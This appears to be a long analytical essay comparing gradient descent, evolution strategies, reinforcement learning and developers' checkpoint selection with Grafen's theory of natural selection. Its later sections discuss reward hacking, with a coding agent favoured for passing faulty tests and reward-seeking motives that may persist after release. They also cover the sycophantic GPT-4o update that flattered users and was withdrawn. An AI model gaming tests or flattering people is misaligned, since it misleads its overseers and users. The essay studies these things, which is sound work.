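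When Grimmer's assumptions hold, they nearly satisfy Grafen's, because individuals reproduce separately, mutation has no preferred direction, and fitness depends only on genotype. The theorems could then apply to the imagined population, but a training run follows only one lineage. To reconstruct the population, Grimmer simulates many lineages and weights each by its accumulated fitness. In the example, a lineage at −1.04 would multiply about 1.8 times as fast per generation as one at 0.96. If they started in equal numbers, the first would outnumber the second by about 400 to 1 after ten generations. A developer who trains a single network from θ = 2 does not compare lineages in this way.

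### The six correspondences under gradient descent

Frank and Grimmer compare update rules. Grimmer mentions Grafen's proofs in a footnote but does not test them on an optimizer, so we must translate the six correspondences to gradient descent. We take the maximand to be −L, where L is the loss, and say that a network is optimal if no other parameters give a lower loss. We say there is scope for selection if the next step is expected to change the parameters.

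Potential for positive selection is harder to translate, because a single network has no share of a population to gain. The nearest counterpart is a change to the network that training would push further, rather than undo or leave alone, once someone had made it. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so we consider small changes first.

- I holds. At the lowest point of a smooth loss the slope is zero, so the expected change is zero. A random batch of data may still move the network, but these movements average out.
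- II holds for small changes. If someone moves the best network from −1.04 to −0.9, training returns it to −1.04.
- III fails. A thousand networks at θ = 2 all have the same loss, so selection could not change their average. Gradient descent moves all of them to 1.757.
- IV fails at a poor local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. At 0.96, training undoes every small change, although a better network exists.
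- V no longer gives the right formula. Consider two networks at 2 and −2, with losses of 9.6 and 8.4. One step of gradient descent moves each toward its own valley, and their mean changes only from 0 to −0.003. If each instead left copies in proportion to e^(−L), the mean would move to about −1.07. The average change under gradient descent is the average of metric times gradient, and it does not depend on how the networks compare.
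- VI fails at the same point as IV. At 0.96 there is neither scope nor potential for small changes, but the network is not optimal.

Allowing large changes alters three of these results. If someone moves the best network from −1.04 to 0.5, training carries it on to 0.96, so II fails. IV now holds, because training carries a network moved from 0.96 to −0.5 on to −1.04. VI also holds, but only trivially. With two valleys, training would always carry some large change further, so the "if" part of VI is never true. Gradient descent with small steps does not make such jumps, so the results for small changes describe it better.

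Grafen's results I and II offer little support for treating a trained network as a maximizer. They assume the network is already optimal and imply only that it will stay optimal. His most interesting result is VI, which infers optimality from the absence of selection. For gradient descent, we can conclude at most that the network is at a local minimum.

Choosing between whole networks can do better. A second network that starts at −2 will end near −1.04, and anyone who compares the two final losses will keep it. This works because the second network started on the other side of the hill. Selection can choose between distant alternatives only if they already exist. Gradient descent can improve a network without any alternatives, which is why III fails.

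Erden and Faltings (2025) explain in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that a very large number of parameters gives gradient descent more room to escape poor local minima. An example with one parameter therefore cannot show that large networks often get stuck in them, but it does show that VI is not a theorem about gradient descent.

### Competing circuits

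A single network might still contain a population of circuits, which are combinations of parameters that each carry out part of a calculation. Training strengthens some circuits while others fade. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) explored this idea in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, using networks that learned modular addition, which works like a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 = 3.

A network can solve this task by arranging the numbers around a circle and adding angles. Each possible circle has its own frequency and places the numbers in a different order. There are 29 such circles for a clock with 59 numbers. An untrained network contains a faint, random version of all 29, but typically only three to five remain after training.

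Ding and colleagues compared the circles to species competing for limited resources. A circle's survival rate correlated with the strength of its initial signal (0.85). When the researchers strengthened one circle at the start, it nearly always survived. Circles whose signals grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps also did better. When the network had more room to represent each number, more circles survived.

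One can apply the Price equation here by treating each circle's share of the total signal as its share of a population. The circles then differ, each keeps its own frequency, and their growth factors determine how the shares change. But the circles do not grow independently. One circle could not solve the task, two still left a high loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. The standard equations for interacting species had so many adjustable terms that their predictions became unstable. Simpler linear equations described the signals well, with some pairs of circles helping each other and others competing.

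He, Wang and colleagues later analyzed how frequencies compete inside individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). They proved, for a simplified network, that the frequency with the largest initial signal and the best match between a neuron's incoming and outgoing connections grows exponentially faster than the others. Each neuron ends up with one frequency. In their experiments with a clock of 23 numbers, however, different neurons ended up with different frequencies, and all 11 frequencies remained somewhere in the network. Combining the neurons' outputs then corrected individual errors, much as a majority vote can.

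These results support the claim that circuits compete, but not that the winners maximize anything useful. Circles of different frequencies are mathematically equivalent solutions, and a circle can win because it started with a stronger signal. Such a head start also makes success depend on how common a type already is, which Grafen's fifth assumption rules out. The evidence comes from one simple task, and circuits in a large language model may be much harder to separate into individuals.

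### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are training methods that resemble natural selection more closely. In place of calculating a gradient, they test many slightly altered copies of a model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to train language models with billions of parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add random noise to all the parameters of each.
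2. Give each copy the same kind of task and record its reward.
3. Convert each reward to a z-score, Z, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its Z, average the results, and add a small multiple, α, of this average to the original model.

The next round starts from the updated model and keeps none of the 30 copies. Copies with below-average rewards have negative z-scores, so the update moves the model away from their noise. An organism cannot have a negative number of offspring, so this seems at first to rule out any comparison with reproduction.

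We can still rewrite the update as a selection term. The z-scores average zero, so the average of Z times noise is their covariance. If σ is the size of the noise, the update equals Cov(w, θ) for an imagined population in which each copy has relative fitness w = 1 + (α/σ)Z. Qiu and colleagues set α to half of σ, so w = 1 + Z/2. A copy one standard deviation above average would leave 1.5 offspring for each one left by an average copy, and a copy one standard deviation below would leave 0.5. Only copies more than two standard deviations below average would need a negative number of offspring.

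The covariance is therefore real, but reproduction is missing. Circles and perturbed copies meet different parts of Grafen's list:

| Assumption | Circles in one network | Copies in evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Individuals reproduce separately | Partly: a circle's share can grow, but it has no distinct offspring | No: the algorithm merges the copies into one model |
| 2. Inheritance is unbiased | Yes, if growth counts as reproduction, since each circle keeps its frequency | Only on average: the noise has no preferred direction, but no later model inherits one copy's differences intact |
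| 3. Success is the only systematic cause of change | Yes, if success means growth in signal | Yes: apart from chance, only rewards move the model |
| 4. Every strategy is available | Yes, among the possible frequencies | In principle, but small noise almost never produces distant alternatives |
| 5. Success depends only on one's own phenotype | No: circles help and hinder one another | Nearly: each reward is independent, but its z-score depends on the other rewards |
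| 6. All share one maximand | Doubtful: all affect one loss, but their growth depends on their starting signals | Yes: all face the same reward function |

Evolution strategies also differ from gradient descent on correspondence III. If all the copies earn the same reward, there is no difference in reward to set a direction, so the model stays where it is. Correspondences IV and VI still fail when the noise is small. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015. With that noise, the top of the hill in the example would be almost 600 standard deviations away from a model at 0.96.

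The supply of variation also differs from that in biology. Strong selection uses up the variation in a natural population, and mutation may take a long time to restore it. Frank points out that a related method, CMA-ES, avoids this problem by maintaining enough variation artificially. Qiu and colleagues' method generates fresh noise of the same size in every round, so its variation cannot run out either.

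Evolution strategies can train large models effectively despite their small populations. Qiu and colleagues tested them on Countdown, a task that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 10.0% to 60.5% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning method they tried. Hoy and colleagues found a much smaller gap with a newer model. After 100 rounds, their evolution strategy reached 75.1% on Countdown, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, reached 74.5%.

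The two methods changed the model in very different ways. The evolution strategy moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues attribute most of the movement to chance. Many changes to the parameters have no effect on the task, so the rewards contain no information about them, and the updates in those directions form a random walk. They calculate that the squared distance grows as

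α² × d × T / N

where d is the number of parameters, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies. With their settings and about 4 billion parameters, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds, and they measured 87.28. After 400 rounds the distance was 173.00, roughly double, as one would expect of a random walk.

Genetic drift is similar, since random changes in gene frequencies are also smaller in larger populations. Grafen's third assumption allows such changes because they average zero, but they can still harm a particular model. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that an evolution strategy moved parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did, and that the model progressively lost earlier skills. Hoy and colleagues found mixed effects after training on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from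 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, scores rose by 2.2 percentage points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes the broader claim about forgetting. It argues that the earlier evidence came from a small training set and a single model, training task and benchmark, which makes forgetting hard to distinguish from overfitting. In its own easier experiments, three models trained with evolution strategies improved on average across five unrelated tasks, measured by whether they solved a problem at least once in 32 attempts. The same models got worse when trained with GRPO. How far a model drifts is therefore a poor guide to how much it forgets, because the damage depends on whether the drift affects parameters that other tasks need.

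## Reinforcement learning: selection among a model's responses

Reinforcement learning usually scores the responses of a single model, rather than altered copies of the model as evolution strategies do. A language model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program or a second model assigns each one a reward, and an update makes the responses with higher rewards more probable. We can treat the model's possible responses to a prompt as a population in which each response's share is the probability that the model produces it.

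Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25.

### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theorists, who study populations whose members affect one another's success, describe selection with the replicator equation. If π_i is the share of type i, r_i its payoff and r̄ the average payoff, then

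rate of change of π_i = π_i (r_i − r̄)

Types that do better than average grow, and the rest shrink. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, connect this equation to policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy by following the slope of its expected reward. The closest match is the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities. For a single prompt, the derivation has four steps:

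1. Let d_i be a small change in the probability of response i. The changes sum to zero, and the expected reward rises by the sum of r_i d_i.
2. Measure the size of the update as the sum of d_i²/π_i. A change of 0.01 then counts for more in a rare response than in a common one.
3. Find the update of a given size that gains the most reward. By the standard method for maximizing under constraints, d_i/π_i must equal η(r_i − a) for every response, where η and a are constants.
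4. Multiply both sides by π_i and add up over all the responses. The changes sum to zero, so a must be the average reward, r̄.

The result is d_i = η π_i (r_i − r̄), which is the replicator equation with η as the learning rate.

In the Price equation, the growth factor of each response is w_i = 1 + η(r_i − r̄). The mean of any trait z of the responses, such as their length, therefore changes by η Cov(r, z). This covariance term is a true selection term, which a single network under gradient descent does not have. When the trait is the reward, the change is η times the variance in reward, as in Fisher's theorem. In the example, the variance is 0.1125.

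Developers more often use the ordinary gradient. A network gives each response a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by making each probability proportional to e raised to the score. The ordinary gradient changes each score by η π_i (r_i − r̄), which in the example is −0.15, +0.075 and +0.075 times η. The average of these changes, weighted by probability, is −0.06. Each probability then changes by π_i × (change in its own score − average change in score):

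| Response | Probability | Reward | Replicator rate | Ordinary gradient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.6 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.054 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.075 | +0.0405 |
| Best | 0.1 | 1 | +0.075 | +0.0135 |

The best response gains as much as the middling one under the replicator equation, but only a third as much under the ordinary gradient. Rare responses gain less under the ordinary gradient because a response's probability enters the calculation twice.

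The ordinary gradient can even lower the best response's probability. If the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01, the ordinary gradient lowers it at a rate of 0.0003, while the replicator equation raises it at a rate of 0.006. The covariance with reward therefore no longer gives the change in a response's share, so Correspondence V fails for the ordinary gradient.

The loss is temporary if the updates are small and exact. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a mixture of fixed policies whose weights follow the same rule. It proves that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward eventually shrinks toward zero. It also proves that if two equally good policies start with different weights, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller grows, whereas the replicator equation would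 leave it unchanged.

The delay matters when rewards change. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which a player tries to match an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent chooses heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By then the learner has given tails a low probability, and the ordinary gradient raises that probability only slowly. A learner that follows the replicator equation recovers much faster.

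### Grafen's assumptions applied to responses

Hennes and colleagues do not discuss Grafen's proofs, so we have to compare his six assumptions with reinforcement learning ourselves.

1. Individuals reproduce separately. Responses do not reproduce. A model writes a response, a program scores it, and only the change in the policy remains. We can still calculate the growth factor of each response's share, but its "offspring" are just a larger share of future samples. Finished models, which developers can copy or discard, are closer to organisms in this respect.

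2. Inheritance is unbiased. This holds trivially, because a given string of words has the same traits before and after an update.

3. Success is the only systematic cause of change. This holds under the replicator equation if success means reward. But biologists count offspring after the fact, whereas developers assign rewards in advance, and an update rule need not convert equal rewards into equal growth. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. A correct answer with a reward of 1 gets a push of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one in eight, but only 1 if four of the eight are correct. Frank makes the general point that fitness equals relative performance only when performance accounts for all the forces acting on the shares.

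4. Every strategy is available. The replicator equation multiplies a share that already exists, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero, as *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but training cannot reward a response that the model never happens to write.

5. Success depends only on one's own phenotype. The replicator equation meets this condition when rewards are fixed, since the average reward affects everyone alike. The ordinary gradient does not, because growth also depends on how common a response already is. Real networks have a further problem, which is that all responses share the same weights, so an update that favors one response changes the probabilities of others.

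6. All share one maximand. This holds for responses to the same prompt. Responses to an easy prompt and a hard one resemble birds on a rich island and a poor one, but GRPO compares rewards only within a prompt, so responses to easy prompts gain no advantage.

Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated the effect of shared weights. They taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions in two roles, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labeled A. The model came to answer almost always as Alice, and its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63. Its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, even though the training never rewarded or penalized a response to a B question.

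Random rewards also test correspondence III, which implies that no probability should change on average if rewards are unrelated to the responses. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a language model with random rewards on 100 math prompts. Its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge hardly declined and it became slightly more certain of its answers. Clay and colleagues explain that a model produces its most probable responses more often, so these receive more of the random rewards. In genetic drift, too, chance alone can eliminate variation, and the most common type is the most likely to take over. But when the researchers used 10,000 varied prompts, the model became less certain and lost abilities in every area, which drift does not explain.

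Reinforcement learning thus comes closer to Grafen's assumptions than gradient descent on a loss does. If each response had its own adjustable probability, rewards stayed fixed and training followed the replicator equation, the policy would converge on the highest-reward response among those that started with a nonzero probability. Nothing like sexual reproduction could break up a successful response. However, a real network has too few parameters to adjust each response's probability independently, and developers often do not aim for the maximum reward alone.

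### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Training on reward alone can make a model's language less fluent or encourage it to exploit flaws in the scoring. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. The policy then maximizes

expected reward − β × average of ln(π_i/π0_i)

where π0_i is the starting probability of response i and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average, taken over the model's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old one.

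At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help. This means that r_i − β ln(π_i/π0_i) is the same for every response, and rearranging gives

π_i proportional to π0_i × exp(r_i/β)

In the example, β = 0.5 gives probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so the middling response is still the most likely. With β = 0.1, the best response's probability rises to 0.98. The policy gives the best response all of the probability only if β is zero.

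Biologists call a similar compromise mutation-selection balance, in which mutation keeps restoring types that selection removes. Suppose again that carriers of a trait leave 1.2 offspring each and non-carriers 0.8, and that a tenth of the carriers' offspring lose the trait. Each carrier then leaves an average of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 offspring with the trait. Carriers stop spreading when the average number of offspring across the whole population is also 1.08, which happens when carriers make up 70% of the population.

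The two balances arise because mutation violates assumption 2 by making offspring differ from their parents, while the penalty violates assumption 5 by making a response's success depend on how common it has become. If a third of the carriers' offspring lost the trait, carriers would die out, but under the penalty the best response always ends up more probable than it was at the start. A penalized policy does maximize something, but the quantity it maximizes is a property of the whole set of probabilities, whereas Grafen's is a property of each individual.

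### New solutions or old ones

If training can only reward what a model already writes, it may only amplify solutions the model could already find. Researchers have studied this possibility mainly with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. They compare the trained model with the base model it started from.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A high pass@1 indicates that a model is reliable, and a high pass@256 that it can solve many problems at least occasionally. They tested several model families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

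In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 450 steps. On 821 held-out competition problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, a base model given enough attempts solved 23 problems, including all 19 that its trained counterpart solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that a trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made models more reliable but did not give them new ways to reason.

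The main training runs did not include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the penalty does not explain the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 became much worse, which is surprising because the penalty is supposed to preserve the starting model's variety. Shared weights may partly explain the narrowing, because a style of reasoning that succeeds on most problems can displace a rarer style needed for the remaining problems.

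*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k credits correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. When both the reasoning and the answer had to be correct, trained models did better at every k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this problem and read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it solved. For 24 of 25 problems, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The objection therefore weakens their results in mathematics more than their results in programming.

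Clay and colleagues tested how much a model's starting point matters by training models to produce a particular movie quotation, rewarding only the full quotation. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that had never produced it in 10,000 samples before training stayed at zero.

They then rewarded partial progress on a single competition problem. A model that initially solved it 3.9% of the time reached 10.2% when rewarded only for the final answer, and 92.2% when also rewarded for each of five intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behavior that is almost absent from the base model. But 3.9% is not negligible, and the researchers had to know the solution to reward its steps. When they suppressed the correct answer to 0% before training, the model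 failed to reach it with either reward, although it relearned some of the steps.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide better evidence for novelty in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols according to known rules, so they could check every step. They then rewarded it only for reaching the correct final symbol. On the harder problems, the model could fit a solution within its length limit only by combining several rules into one step. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve such problems within 16 attempts. A 4-billion-parameter language model showed similar gains when simplifying logical circuits. In seven of nine cases, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never demonstrated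 or required.

The replicator equation doesn't rule this out because a model builds a response from many steps, and training can strengthen a step wherever it proves useful. If a solution needs ten steps, each with a probability of 0.1, the chance of writing the whole solution is one in ten billion. If training on easier problems raises each step's probability to 0.9, the chance becomes about 35%, even though the model has never written that solution before. Shared weights, which violate assumption 5, help to overcome the limit in assumption 4. Sexual reproduction can likewise bring together useful genes that spread in different lineages.

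Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with a simpler method, which trains the model to imitate only successful responses. With the simpler method, the model learned useless or invalid steps that happened to occur in those responses, much as a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. GRPO reduces this problem by comparing successes with failures on the same prompt, so a step becomes more probable only if it is more common among the successes.

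Other experiments also suggest that what a model has already learned matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown learned to solve problems with more numbers, and with structures they had not seen in training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning combines skills when the model has already learned each one separately. But in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, the base model also had to have seen rules applied one after another, in addition to practicing them individually.

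The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions that even a large number of attempts is an imperfect measure of what a base model can do, so it is hard to prove that a solution was entirely absent. But training can make a solution routine even if the base model almost never completes it, provided the model can already produce its parts. For Grafen's theorems, the set of available strategies then includes whatever training can assemble from steps that the model sometimes takes. This set is broader than the responses the base model usually writes but narrower than all possible texts, and nobody can list its members in advance.

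### Reward as a criterion and reward as a goal

Even a policy that earned the highest possible reward might not pursue reward, just as an animal can behave optimally without solving Grafen's optimization program. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, and these need not be about reward. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can, the robot may come to care about trash and not the button.

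Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents with high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek reward. He replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing organisms that seek it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects just as strongly. The Price equation supports this, because η Cov(r, z) is identical for two traits that always occur together in training.

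The best reply is that doing the intended task does not always earn the most reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward depends partly on how many tests its program passes. If some tests are faulty, an agent that aims for reward will still pass them, while one that aims to write correct code will sometimes lose reward. The covariances then differ, and training favors the first agent.

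This reply shows that training can favor reward-seeking, but not that training must produce it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that could all lead to the most strongly selected behavior. A system might seek reward or something closely connected to its influence after release. It might want something else that such influence would help it achieve. Or it might have a mixture of other motives that happen to produce the same behavior. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that systems that behave identically in training can behave very differently after release.

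The type of algorithm matters too. Turner's argument covers policy gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. A program that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward is a clear example. Turner has since accepted that language models understand the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce existing reward-seeking thoughts.

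Turner's definition of a reward optimizer suggests how to test whether a particular system is one. Researchers would have to offer it a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting reward, and see which it reliably chooses.

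## Developers' choices among checkpoints and variants

Gradient descent and reinforcement learning change a model's parameters. Developers also choose between whole models. A saved model can have descendants but a response to a prompt cannot, so developer selection looks like the closest counterpart to the process in Grafen's proofs.

### How laboratories choose

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Researchers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one candidate model. The candidate went through automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, and long conversations with experienced staff, which the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and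 usage. By this stage the company was mostly deciding whether to replace the current model with a single candidate, so the population had only two members.

Developers sometimes test many checkpoints without selecting among them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests on the final release candidate and on several snapshots from different points in training, some with safety training and others with no safeguards. Anthropic tested the snapshots to learn how dangerous capabilities developed during training.

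Smaller projects often describe the choice in more detail. *TrialJev* (2026), which trains models to judge whether patients qualify for clinical trials, kept the checkpoints with the lowest loss on data from 15 patients. In one run, this loss varied between 0.54 and 1.04 across checkpoints, so the minimum was partly luck. For one small model, the selected checkpoints had about the same loss as guessing would give, although accuracy in some runs later reached 65–67%. Selecting by accuracy could have led to different checkpoints.

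If developers release the winning checkpoint or variant, discard the rest and stop there, this one-off choice improves the model they release but not later models. The candidates vary and survive unequally, but they leave no offspring, so Lewontin's heredity condition has nothing to apply to.

Selection becomes cumulative when the next round of training starts from the selected model. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) calls such a sequence a "checkpoint lineage". In its speech recognition models for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, version 7, for example, starts with the weights of the selected version 6 but not its optimizer state, which includes information from earlier training steps.

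### The best of eight

If a laboratory trains eight variants whose test scores follow a bell curve, the highest score lies, on average, about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 0.56 for two variants, about 2.00 for 27, and 2.25 for 50, so each extra variant adds less than the one before.

The winner's true quality usually exceeds the average by less than its score does. If quality also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of ρ with the score, a variant that scores one standard deviation above average is expected to be ρ standard deviations above average in quality. For the best of eight,

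expected gain in quality = 1.42 × ρ × standard deviation of quality

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 4. Scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and ρ is 3/5 = 0.6. The winner scores about 7.1 points above average, but its expected quality is only 1.42 × 0.6 × 3, or about 2.6 points, above average. The other 4.5 points are random error, which a second test would not reproduce.

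A longer test reduces random error but doesn't help if the test consistently measures the wrong thing. If ρ were −0.2, the best scorer of eight would be, on average, 0.28 standard deviations worse than a variant picked at random.

### Private tests on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many variants there and could then publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025.

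Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly replied that the identical models' margins of error overlapped, so their difference was ordinary noise. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average. But the objection by Singh and colleagues requires only noise, because a company that can choose its best score will tend to choose one that noise has raised. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high.

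Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The best-of-n arithmetic then implies a standard error of about 5 points per score, so the disagreement depends largely on how many votes each variant receives. Arena also notes that the gain disappears as new users vote on the released model. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena planned to label the score provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes.

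The 38-point gap between the two different variants is about 2.2 times its standard error, so part of it is probably real. Arena considers finding such differences a benefit of private testing because it helps developers identify their best models. Private testing does help with this to the extent that votes reflect quality.

A variant can score highly without gaining more copies. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. If a company enters one variant and releases another, the winning score does not increase the entered variant's growth factor.

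### Selection that accumulates

Animal and plant breeders predict the result of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h² S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, and the response, R, is how far their offspring exceed it. Heritability, h², is the slope of the line that relates offspring to their parents. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* explains that a trait's response therefore depends on both how strongly selection acts and how much of the variation is heritable.

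The equation follows from the Price equation. Weighting parents by their fitness raises the mean trait by Cov(w, z), which is S. If the offspring of a parent with trait z average z̄ + h²(z − z̄), where z̄ is the population mean, then the mean of all the offspring is z̄ + h² S.

For the eight variants, S is 7.1 points of test score. If successors inherit the winner's quality but not its luck, h² is 0.6² = 0.36 and R is again about 2.6 points. A one-off choice produces the same gain, but in a lineage the next round builds on it. Five rounds of eight variants would gain about 12.8 points if each round supplies new variation of the same size. Testing 40 variants at once and keeping the best would gain only about 3.9.

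The breeder's equation applies only if the next round starts from the winners, successors' quality depends roughly linearly on their parents' quality, and nothing else shifts the average. Ordinary model development violates the last condition because developers keep training the winners' successors. If selection raises quality by 2.6 points and this training adds 4 points to every successor, quality rises by 6.6 points. In the Price equation, with z as true quality, the 2.6 points count as selection and the 4 as transmission. Grafen's second assumption excludes any such systematic change in transmission. Rapid improvement between releases is therefore poor evidence of strong selection.

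Heritability can also be low because a model that does well now may be a poor starting point for further training. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared two starting points for reinforcement learning. One model had been trained to imitate example responses, and the other had also been trained on pairs of better and worse responses. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the second model was still ahead overall, so the developers built on it. But on a difficult mathematics competition the first model had almost caught up, so little of the second model's original lead remained after this stage.

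Developers can allow for this by judging a checkpoint by the models later trained from it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which adapts DeepSeek-V4 models to problems in operations research, selects checkpoints from one stage of training for their value as starting points for the next. It compares models that went through both stages with models that skipped the earlier one, so any difference in their final scores reflects the starting point. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by its daughters' milk.

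A model can also have more than one parent. In the Kenyan project, the developers averaged the weights of the three best checkpoints of a Kikuyu model. The result had a word error rate of 53.39%, slightly worse than the 53.35% of the best single checkpoint. A discarded variant can influence later models without leaving any descendants, which Grafen's third assumption rules out. This can happen when a company trains later models on the questions that users put to the variant. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants on Chatbot Arena instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

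### Rival definitions of a model's fitness

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) defines an AI system's fitness as how much it propagates. This could mean the number of copies running, how long the model stays in service, or the number of successors developers train from it.

These measures can disagree. Imagine a cheap assistant that a company runs in large numbers for two years, and an expensive research model that it soon retires but uses as the basis for most of its later work. Let z be 1 for the cheap model and 0 for the expensive one, and count each model once in the starting population. The selection term then changes sign with the definition:

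| Definition of fitness | Cheap model | Expensive model | Selection term for cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running | 9,000 | 1,000 | +0.4 |
| Months in service | 24 | 6 | +0.3 |
| Successors trained from it | 1 | 4 | −0.3 |

Assumption 6 fails until someone defines fitness, because the two models do not share a quantity to maximize. The right definition depends on the population. If the population is all running programs, the number of copies is the natural measure, and selection can change the proportions of existing models but cannot produce a new one. The number of successors is a better measure for a trait that builds up over generations of models. Time in service measures survival, and a model can survive for years without leaving any successors.

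None of these numbers is a test score. Developers may use scores to decide which models to copy, keep or train further, but they also consider price, safety and release timing.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

An update that OpenAI released in April 2025 did well by one of these measures, because it spread very widely, and badly by another, because it lasted less than a week. The company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Unlike natural selection,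 developers can bring back a type that has died out, for as long as they keep the checkpoint.

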